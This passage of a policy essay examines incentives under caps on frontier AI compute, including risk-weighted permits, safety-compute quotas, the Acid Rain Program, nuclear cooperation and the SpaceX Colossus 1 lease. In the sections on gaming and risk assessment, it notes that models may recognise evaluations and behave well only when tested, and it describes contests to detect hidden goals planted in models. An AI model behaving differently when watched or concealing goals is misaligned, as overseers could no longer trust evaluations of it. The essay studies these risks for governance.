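Models that a company trains and runs within a cap could still be dangerous. Making them safer takes research and safeguards such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. Supporters of a cap want more of both, so the incentive argument applies to safety work as fully as it does to verification. The argument is even stronger if the cap, like the halt in the MIRI draft, ends only once alignment research has succeeded, because faster research would then let frontier investors resume investing sooner.

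As with verification, companies left to themselves will do too little of this work, because a developer that discovers how to stop models from deceiving people earns only what its own customers will pay for the improvement. The 6% in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) is the company's own estimate for a single week. In Larsen and Dean's example, other research starts with about the same share of research compute, since it gets 4% of all compute and capability research gets 64%. Their reallocation would raise the 4% to 11%.

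Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that starts with 5% of its compute on safety. Half of what it learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share s:

learning rate = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%)

Doubling the share to 10% therefore raises learning by about a fifth. Even so, moving compute from customers to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe in the model from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had over 18 months. The starting probabilities are judgements and the square root is an assumption, so these figures are not forecasts. The more useful result is that, in the model, it is better to spend much of the safety compute near the start, because safety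 knowledge gained early reduces every later risk.

A government that wants to buy safety research must first be able to identify it. ETO, which tracks trends in AI research, had to write its own definition of the field because no widely accepted standard exists. Safety also has no unit of measurement, so inspectors can't count it the way they count chips.

### Permits weighted by risk

One way to pay for safety is to charge safer developers fewer permits. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article that the World Economic Forum published in February 2026, proposes to do this within a tradable permit scheme. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap their total compute. Independent evaluators would examine each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would determine a multiplier m. A run of C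 operations would then need

permits = m × C

With a multiplier of 0.8, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need permits for 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme. *AI Cap-and-Trade*, by contrast, would reward developers for using fewer operations, which doesn't make a model safer.

A multiplier of 0.8 would save the developer $7.7 million on permits for the run. An H100 at full speed performs about 3.2 × 10^22 operations a year, so the run takes about 3,170 chip-years. At the earlier permit value of $12,100 per chip-year, permits for the whole run cost $38 million without the discount.

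Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. If monitoring this run also took another 20% of compute, and that compute needed no permit, it would cost about $5 million. The developer would save money overall if the monitoring lowered the multiplier to 0.87 or less.

Rewarding safety would loosen the physical cap substantially if many developers qualified. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, permits for 10^27 FLOP would allow 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP of actual compute (1 / 0.8 = 1.25), an increase of a quarter.

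Christoph could answer that the scheme is meant to limit risk, and that a quarter more compute at four-fifths of the risk per operation leaves total risk unchanged. But this holds only if the multiplier is accurate and risk rises in proportion to compute. If the safeguards cut risk per operation by 10% instead of 20%, total risk rises by 12.5%. Larger runs also produce more capable models, which may be dangerous in new ways.

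The relation that Ho and colleagues estimated between compute and capability implies that a run 25% larger gains 0.168 × ln 1.25 ≈ 0.037 units of capability, about what better algorithms add in six or seven weeks. A multiplier of 0.5 would double the compute, which is worth nearly five months. If a cap is meant to gain a year, losing six or seven weeks is probably tolerable, but losing nearly five months isn't.

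A regulator can keep the multipliers from loosening the cap by issuing fewer permits. If the average multiplier, weighted by compute, is 0.8, permits for 0.8 × 10^27 hold actual compute at 10^27. A developer then gains only by being safer than average, because if everybody earns 0.8, the price of each permit rises by a quarter and nobody is better off. Alternatively, the regulator could set the multiplier at 1 for the safest developers and 1.25 for riskier ones. This keeps the ratio between their multipliers the same, and total compute can't exceed the cap.

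Timing is also a problem, because developers need permits before training but evaluators can test a model only afterwards. A deposit would solve this. The developer would hand in permits for the full 10^26 and get a fifth of them back if the finished model passed.

Christoph also compares the scheme to bank regulation, which requires more capital for riskier loans. Banks' experience suggests adding a floor. Large banks could calculate many risk weights with their own models, and some arrived at much lower weights than others for similar loans. In 2017 regulators agreed that a bank's risk-weighted total must be at least 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. A floor of 0.725 on the multipliers would keep a compute cap from loosening by more than 38%.

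### Paying in money

A government could instead give the same developer $7.7 million in cash and leave the multiplier at 1. The developer would be equally well off, and total frontier compute would stay at 10^27 FLOP. An auction of permits for 10^27 FLOP would raise about $383 million at the same price, so the government could pay every developer this bonus and have more than $300 million left. Christoph would spend auction revenue on auditors, evaluation and other safety work in countries that lack them.

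Cash is also easier to match to the value of the work. A developer that trains with 10^26 FLOP saves ten times as much from a given multiplier as one that trains with 10^25, even if both did the same safety research. A university that trains no frontier models saves nothing, though its research may be better than either developer's.

The main advantage of a multiplier over a cash bonus is political, because a government with no budget for safety can still issue permits. A multiplier wouldn't stop a developer from putting its reward into better algorithms, which a limit on operations doesn't restrict, because the developer could spend the money it saved on permits. Where trading is allowed, a developer that is short of permits doesn't need to be paid in compute either, because it can buy permits with a cash bonus.

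### A minimum share of compute for safety

Governments can also require safety work as a condition of doing frontier research. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company must use at least 25% of its compute for safety and at most 5% for capability, so it runs at least five chips on safety for every chip it uses to improve models. A company with a million chips would set aside 250,000 for safety, giving up about $2 billion a year at the normal rental of $7,900 per chip a year. The government pays nothing, so it doesn't subsidise safety work that the company would have done anyway.

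But the company then has a strong reason to fill the quota with work that also improves its models. If auditors had to decide what counts as safety, they would have to judge many projects in a field without an agreed definition. The AI Futures Project would have them do something easier and check that the company has published all the code and results from that compute, with limited exceptions. A company gains little by hiding capability research in the quota if its rivals can read the results, and outsiders would notice flagrant abuse.

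Publication takes away the company's private advantage, but a published capability advance still raises capabilities everywhere, including in countries outside the cap. Some safety results, such as detailed ways around a safeguard, are too dangerous to publish, and a company could hide other work among these exceptions. A company could also run 250,000 chips on pointless experiments and publish all the results. Even honest work has diminishing returns. With Gan's formula, raising the share from 5% to 25% increases learning by only 62%.

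*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 19 November, proposed tying the same share to a capability level. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost.

The score of 205 is based on the assumption that danger doubles with every five points. Perhaps the most expensive AI attack so far, a hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, did $3 billion to $6 billion of damage when the best public model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. A score of 205 is 36 points higher, or about seven doublings, which would raise the damage to between $440 billion and $880 billion. That range includes the cost of Chernobyl, about $700 billion.

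The post describes this as heavily simplified, and both steps are weak. The cost of a reactor's safety systems is a poor guide to how much safety research AI needs, and nobody has measured how damage grows with the index. The trigger also comes late. Gan's results favour spending early, but in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, AI outperforms top experts at about 210, only five points above the trigger. The post defends its small demand as a precedent that companies might accept. This is plausible, since a company may readily promise something that costs it nothing yet. But a company at 204, just below the trigger, would have reason to keep its score down, so someone outside the company would have to run the tests.

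### Scrubbers in the Acid Rain Program

The United States has already tried rewarding a particular way of cutting pollution under a cap. The Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and let owners trade allowances of one ton each. In its first phase, from 1995 to 1999, owners could comply by buying allowances, burning lower-sulphur coal or fitting scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke.

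Congress set aside up to 3.5 million extra allowances for plants that adopted a technology able to remove 90% of their sulphur dioxide, which in practice meant scrubbers. Those plants could delay their cuts by two years. From 1997 to 1999 they also earned a second allowance for every ton they cut beyond the standard.

The plants in the first phase received roughly 5.5 million basic allowances a year, so the reserve added about an eighth to the five-year total. Owners applied for more allowances than the reserve held, but only 27 of the phase's 261 generating units complied by adding scrubbers, while about half switched to lower-sulphur coal or blended it in. Not all 27 can be attributed to the bonus, because several coal states were also pressing their utilities to install scrubbers.

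Critics objected that Congress had favoured one technology and the miners of high-sulphur coal in the Midwest and Appalachia, whose customers might otherwise have bought coal from Wyoming. The economist Denny Ellerman and colleagues at MIT estimated that in 1995 removing a ton cost about $280 with scrubbers and about $150 by switching to lower-sulphur coal. By early 1996 allowances were selling for around $70. Under a cap with tradable allowances, owners already earn the same for every ton they remove, so an extra payment for one method tends to draw them away from cheaper ones.

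This criticism applies less to rewards for AI safety. Regulators could measure sulphur dioxide at the chimney, so they didn't need to choose a remedy. Nobody can measure a model's danger that way, so a government may have to pay for remedies that probably reduce it. Without such a measurement, the government is also more likely to back the wrong remedy, which is a reason to support several and be ready to drop some.

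For the program's second phase, from 2000, the law also limited basic allocations to 8.9 million tons a year and required regulators to cut every plant's share in proportion if the total exceeded that. Regulators could apply the same rule to safety bonuses under a compute cap.

### Safety work that also advances capability

Some of the best-known safety research has also made models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI do what people want, and it later made chatbots good enough to sell. If a government rewards such work, it may also be rewarding capability progress that its own cap doesn't count. Gan finds that a government loses little by committing to a fixed rule before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability.

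Larsen and Dean count any work that advances capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer a definition that is too broad to one that is too narrow, because exempting capability work does more damage to a cap than restricting harmless work does. They don't mind how the definition treats activities that use very little compute.

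The obvious drawback is that a researcher whose idea would improve both safety and capabilities gets no reward. But that researcher needs the reward least, because customers will pay for a more capable model. The incentive argument supports paying for work that the market wouldn't fund. *Defining alignment research* adds that careful capability research could in theory solve safety problems too, but that in practice developers face pressure to improve average performance at the expense of the worst cases, which matter most for safety.

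IFP would also direct resources towards making society more resilient, including through defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Repairing a hospital's software or improving a city's air filters helps protect people from AI misuse without making the next model more capable.

### Work chosen because it scores well

If a government pays for measurable results, safety researchers will move towards problems with clear measures, whether or not those problems matter most. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that AI will speed up most capability research before safety research, mainly because capability research has clearer feedback signals. Some safety problems also have clearer feedback signals than others.

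A developer paid for good test results might produce a model that behaves well only during tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Keeping tests secret makes it harder for a developer to train for them, but helps less if the model can tell when it is being tested.

Some factories made more of the waste gas HFC-23 so that they could earn credits for burning it. A developer paid for every flaw it fixed could similarly profit from careless training. It would be better to pay outsiders to find the flaws and have the developer fix them at its own expense.

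### How well anyone can assess the risk

A risk multiplier also requires an overall estimate of how dangerous a developer's models are. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

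If a regulator had granted Anthropic a multiplier of 0.8 because of that low risk, it would have rewarded the company mostly for its models' limited capabilities. The discount would then have made it easier for the company to train more capable ones.

The terms of the review were also unsuitable for deciding a payment. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but a company should not have a veto over its own score when millions of dollars are at stake.

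METR has also reviewed Anthropic's case about a different danger, AI that automates research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. For the August report, METR had extensive access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So reviewers with good access can agree with a company about the danger and still be unsure which side of a threshold its models are on. If a multiplier were tied to such a threshold, that uncertainty would mean a large loss for one side or the other.

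Supporters of risk-based rewards can reply that assessment will improve, and faster if companies are rewarded for producing evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

The AI Futures Project also considers a ceiling on risk the best long-run rule, because it would give companies reason to choose safer algorithms even if they were ten times less efficient. Its example is a 1% existential risk per month, which adds up to about 11% over a year, while 3% a month adds up to 31%. An assessor who can't tell 1% from 3% can't enforce the rule. For now, regulators could more safely reward particular safeguards that either work or don't.

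### What to buy by result and what to fund with grants

A government can pay by result if somebody other than the researcher can check the result within a reasonable time.

| Work | What the payer can check | How to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | How often hired attackers get past them | By result |
| Finding flaws in released models | Whether another team can reproduce the flaw | Bounties for outsiders |
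| Methods for detecting hidden goals | Whether they find goals that testers planted | Partly by result |
| Repeating earlier experiments | Whether the team followed its plan | A fixed fee, whatever the outcome |
| Theory, and research on failures nobody has yet seen | Very little for years | Grants |

The third row shows the strengths and limits of payment by result. Suppose a government trains 100 models and plants a hidden goal in 50 of them. It pays $100,000 for each planted goal that a team finds and deducts $100,000 for each false alarm. A team that flags every model earns nothing, while one that finds 40 of the goals with five false alarms earns $3.5 million. The contest therefore rewards skill, but planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident in training, so even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a commercial model is safe.

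Theory, research on unknown failures and early work on detection methods need grants. An advance market commitment wouldn't help, because nobody can yet write the specification for a model with safe goals. Funders have to choose promising questions, pay promising people to work on them and accept that many projects will fail.

Grants can also take the form of access to AI. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* recommends that companies give safety researchers privileged access. A university team could then use a company's best models to speed up its work, and it would need no frontier permits if it only ran existing models.

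## Rewarding compute that the cap permits

Most AI customers pay to run existing models, which a cap on frontier compute still allows. The ordinary argument for returns applies almost unchanged to this permitted compute. A hospital that wants more computing to read scans will get it only if somebody expects to profit from supplying it, and supporters of the cap have no reason to object to chips used only for such work. Owners can also keep earning from chips they already have, which makes a cap easier for them to accept.

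If automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, IFP wants governments to give companies incentives to move compute and staff out of it. These could go to safety work, serving users, or applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. IFP wants officials to plan the move in advance and keep the companies commercially viable during it. Westover and Sheffield add that giving outsiders access to models spreads power and lets the public learn what the models can do.

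Even the strictest proposal, the MIRI draft, leaves owners something to sell, because companies could keep running existing models. They could not train new ones on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which they estimate took about 5 × 10^24. Owners would also keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it is, under inspection, and the owner of a small cluster that had to move to a bigger site could keep using it remotely.

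### Moving compute to customers

In the AI Futures Project's example, the minimum share for outside customers is 70%. That is far above present practice at one frontier lab, whose 2026 accounts, cited by Gan, show that at most 27% of its compute spending went on paying customers.

Suppose a company has a million chips and its customers want only 400,000 of them at today's prices. To comply, it would have to cut prices until customers wanted 700,000. Customers would get cheaper AI, and the government would pay nothing. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure how capable the models are and adjust the minimum as it learns how well the rule works. Its members call the proposals tentative and say they spent most of a week on them.

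Larsen and Dean cap capability research instead and let companies decide how to use the rest of their compute. In their illustration, most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%, while the share for misuse monitoring rises from 4% to 11%. Their estimate of a year's delay assumes a stricter cap of 15%, so the allocation in the illustration would presumably produce a shorter delay. They call the estimate rough, and say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail. They don't expect a year to be enough, and suggest using it to adopt a lasting regime such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

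A share cap also weakens as companies buy chips. Cutting research from 64% of compute to 15% leaves it with less than a quarter of its former chips. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. A company growing at that pace would regain its former research compute in about 16 months, and one that quadrupled its compute every year, as OpenAI recently did, in less than 13. Research would still be slower than without the cap, because its compute would otherwise have grown too. To keep research compute constant while total compute tripled each year, regulators would have to lower the limit from 15% to 5% after one year and to less than 2% after two.

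For this reason some people prefer to restrict which models a company may use in its research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), two members of the AI Futures Project rate a compute cap as about equal to a rule that researchers may use only older models, or slightly better. Politics aside, they would adopt both, since the cap slows research immediately and the rule on models does more in the long run. In August the project had advised governments to choose between a minimum customer share and a restriction on research models.

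Customers around the world would gain less than the jump from 19% to 51% suggests. Epoch AI thinks the five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as smaller companies' models, recommendation feeds, robots and biology research. If the five hold 45% and all follow Larsen and Dean's illustration, they would move about 14% of the world's compute to customers. If everything outside the five already counts as permitted use, total permitted use would grow by a little under a quarter. Rental prices would therefore fall much less than if every owner had been doing frontier research.

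### Whether the two kinds of compute can be kept apart

Rewarding permitted compute requires regulators to distinguish it from frontier compute, but the same chips can often be used for both. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its computing capacity "a single, fungible pool", which it can move between research, customers and internal needs. Anthropic also warns in the filing that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly, so the pool isn't perfectly fungible.

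Deciding what to count is hard even when a company is honest. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that before a model's final training run, companies use compute on experiments, on generating data and on models they never release. A rule that counted only the final run as frontier compute would class all of this other compute as permitted, so it might qualify for a reward.

Rewarding inference doesn't help much either, because companies also run finished models in their own research. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that developers' growing use of inference may be undermining rules based on training compute, such as the threshold of 10^26 operations in a Biden-era executive order. Some work both serves customers and contributes to capabilities. In Larsen and Dean's example, 2% of a company's compute serves customers in exchanges that are later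 used in training. Counting it as capability work raises that work's share of the company's compute from 64% to 66%.

Westover and Sheffield note that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would avoid these problems. They reject this definition because it would leave companies no compute for safety or for customers. Some cases will be unclear under any narrower definition, and they don't claim that theirs measures exactly what improves a model.

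Even with perfect records, a subsidy for one use could support the other. Suppose a company has a million chips, half serving customers and half doing research, and a government pays for 200,000 more to serve customers. The company may respond by moving 200,000 of its older chips to research. Customers are then served by as many chips as before, while research has 40% more. Only a limit on the research itself prevents this. The limit would have to be on the amount, because capping research at 50% of the company's chips would still let it grow by 20%, to 600,000 chips.

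### What else the subsidy would buy

A bigger stock of chips is harmless only while the cap lasts. Suppose subsidies for permitted work raise the stock from 10 million chips to 15 million, and then the cap collapses. If developers go back to using the same fraction of chips for research as before, they will have 50% more research chips than they would have without the subsidies. In Gan's model, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so research would run about 22% faster.

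AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two conditions for a restriction to lead to faster progress later: the restriction has to end suddenly or be evaded, and developers have to be able to recover most of the progress they lost. A subsidised stock of chips helps them recover it, but the same stock is useful if governments end the cap gradually because safety research has succeeded.

Some governments might want the larger stock for this reason. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts America's lead over China in compute at about nine to one, and argues that the lead matters more as AI improves, because more chips can run more AI researchers and workers. An American government that believed this could subsidise data centres for hospitals mainly to stay ahead of China. China would have the same reason to build, and each government would doubt that the other's subsidy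 was for medicine.

Subsidies for new chips also help fund the development of better ones, because chip makers pay for that work out of sales. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a budget that buys 100 units of computing today would buy 169 in two years. A government that adopted the MIRI draft would restrict research into more efficient AI chips, but if it also subsidized chip purchases, it would give chip makers more money and more reason to do that research. Subsidizing the use of existing chips also supports demand, but its effect on research is weaker.

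Finally, serving customers brings money to the companies the cap is meant to restrain. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on compute was reportedly set to double from about $3 billion to $6 billion a quarter. Revenue supplied some of that money and made investors more willing to supply the rest. If a cap limits only the share of compute that goes to research, subsidising a company's customer business lets it buy more chips and use the permitted share of them for research. A government could avoid some of this by subsidising hospitals and universities instead, and letting them rent compute from companies that train no frontier models.

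### The nuclear comparison

Governments have offered civil technology as a reward for restraint before. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, affirms its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to share equipment, materials and knowledge for it. The danger is that such help can also bring a country closer to building nuclear weapons. In the 1950s, before the treaty existed, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear explosion, in 1974.

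The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann asked whether this was typical in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), which draws on more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. After controlling for other influences, he found that countries that had received more of this help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civil help gives a country trained people and useful facilities, so a weapons programme looks cheaper and more likely to work when the country later feels threatened.

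Others dispute how far this is true. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) blames a narrower kind of help, "sensitive assistance", which means bomb designs, weapons-grade material, or plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Kroenig was also among those who challenged Fuhrmann in *International Security* in 2010. Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to get the bomb. In his account, a power programme gives a country technical skills, but it also attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons project easier to detect, and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

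A count of countries fits Miller's view. Of the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons, seven also generate nuclear power, while more than twenty others generate it without having the bomb. But the agreements Fuhrmann studied cover much more than power stations, including research reactors and training, so both findings can be true. It is also hard to tell whether civil help leads to interest in a bomb or the reverse, since a government that already wants the option of a bomb has a reason to ask for civil help.

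Kroenig's distinction is the most useful part of this debate for compute, and it isn't reassuring. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor needs much more processing before anyone can make a bomb from it, but an advanced AI chip needs no such processing. Belfield, who proposes access to chips as the reward for joining an AI treaty, notes that frontier training and large-scale inference both depend on them. In that respect, a shipment of advanced chips is more like an enrichment plant than a power station.

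Miller's argument about dependence applies better here, at least if the recipient never takes possession of the chips. A country that rents compute in a monitored data centre abroad gets the medical and scientific benefits, and the supplier can cut it off as soon as it breaks the agreement, whereas a country that has received a million chips can keep using them for years. Rented compute is therefore a safer reward, though a government that fears being cut off for other reasons will value it less.

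### Four rules and one data centre

A government that still wants to reward permitted compute must decide what to pay for, such as chips owned, services delivered to customers, chips in monitored sites, or hardware unsuited to frontier training. A recent deal is a good test of these options because the owner of a training cluster turned it over to customer use without a subsidy.

In May 2026 SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, leased its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the site has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Musk as saying that his company had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. Anthropic used the new capacity to serve more customers. Its *Higher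 usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced a doubling of the five-hour limits on Claude Code, the company's programming tool, for most paid plans.

Suppose a government had been offering $1,000 a year for each qualifying chip, or $220 million for the whole site.

| What the government pays for | Payment while the site trains models | Payment once it serves customers |
|---|---|---|
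| Chips owned | $220 million | $220 million |
| Services delivered | $0 | $220 million |
| Chips in monitored sites | $220 million if inspected | $220 million if inspected |
| Hardware unsuited to frontier training | Probably $0 | Probably $0 |

Paying for **chips owned** is the worst of the four. It would give SpaceX a good reason to buy more chips. It would give no reason to convert the site, because SpaceX would collect the same money however it used the chips, even if it switched them off.

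The **services delivered** rule is the only one that rewards the conversion itself. But Anthropic was already paying up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Another $220 million is about 1.5% of that, so SpaceX would almost certainly have signed without it. The rule also has to cover more than the one site, because new capacity for customers at Colossus 1 could free Anthropic's other chips for research. A better version would pay only when a company's service to customers rose across all its sites, and would keep a separate limit on the company's frontier work.

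Paying owners to keep chips in monitored sites gives inspectors access, even if the owners convert nothing. That access can be worth paying for before a cap makes inspection compulsory, though a 300-megawatt building can be found without paying SpaceX to reveal it. The payment should be no more than inspection costs the owner, and should cover only chips that existed on a baseline date, so that it doesn't become another reward for buying chips.

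The answer is least certain under the rule about unsuited hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Colossus 1 combines several types of chip and that this mix may be a key reason Musk leased it out. Yet his company had trained models there. SpaceX might have been paid for a design it found disappointing if suitability were assessed for the whole site, but it would have received nothing if each chip were assessed separately. Assessing each chip is better because a site's layout is easier to change than a chip's design.

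That rule does little for conversions, but it is the best of the four for new purchases. Suppose a chip designed only to run finished models costs $2,000 more than a general-purpose chip that serves the same number of customers. A subsidy slightly above $2,000 would lead a buyer who cares only about cost to choose the specialised chip, leaving one fewer chip that could return to frontier training. The subsidy would need to be paired with a limit on total frontier compute, since a specialised chip can take over customer work from a general-purpose one and free it for frontier training. It would also need regular review, because training methods may change to suit hardware that can't be used for frontier training now.

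### When customers already pay enough

SpaceX converted Colossus 1 because customers wanted the compute. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, which left it short of compute. Epoch AI found that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% by May. In a market like that, companies are eager to serve customers even without a reward.

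A subsidy for a new chip can be justified only when customers won't pay enough and the work also benefits other people. Let R be the yearly rental a user will pay, A the rental an investor needs, and B the yearly benefit to everyone else. The subsidy makes sense if

R < A < R + B

If R is at least A, investors will supply the chip without help. If R + B is less than A, the chip costs more than it is worth. In the earlier example, A was $7,900. A university that studies a neglected disease might be able to pay $5,000, and its results might be worth another $4,000 a year to patients and other researchers. The total of $9,000 exceeds $7,900, so a $2,900 subsidy would be worth paying. It should go to the university, which can then rent from whichever supplier is cheapest.

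For a chip that already exists, A is only the cost of running it. If a ban on frontier training cut the annual rental from $7,900 to $3,000 and running costs were $1,500, the owner would still earn $1,500 a year by serving customers and would need no subsidy. The low rental might later discourage the owner from replacing the chip. But if permitted users won't pay for a replacement, and the benefit to others wouldn't make up the difference, the stock of chips should shrink.

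When the cap limits the total number of chips, subsidizing the university does not add a chip. If scarcity has pushed the rental to $20,000 a year, the university needs $15,000 a year in help to outbid another customer who would have paid nearly $20,000. The subsidy is therefore worthwhile only if the research benefits others by more than $15,000 a year. Reserving a free permit for the university would cost the government just as much, because it would give up the $12,100 a year that the permit would have fetched at auction and would still have to find $2,900 a year towards the chip.
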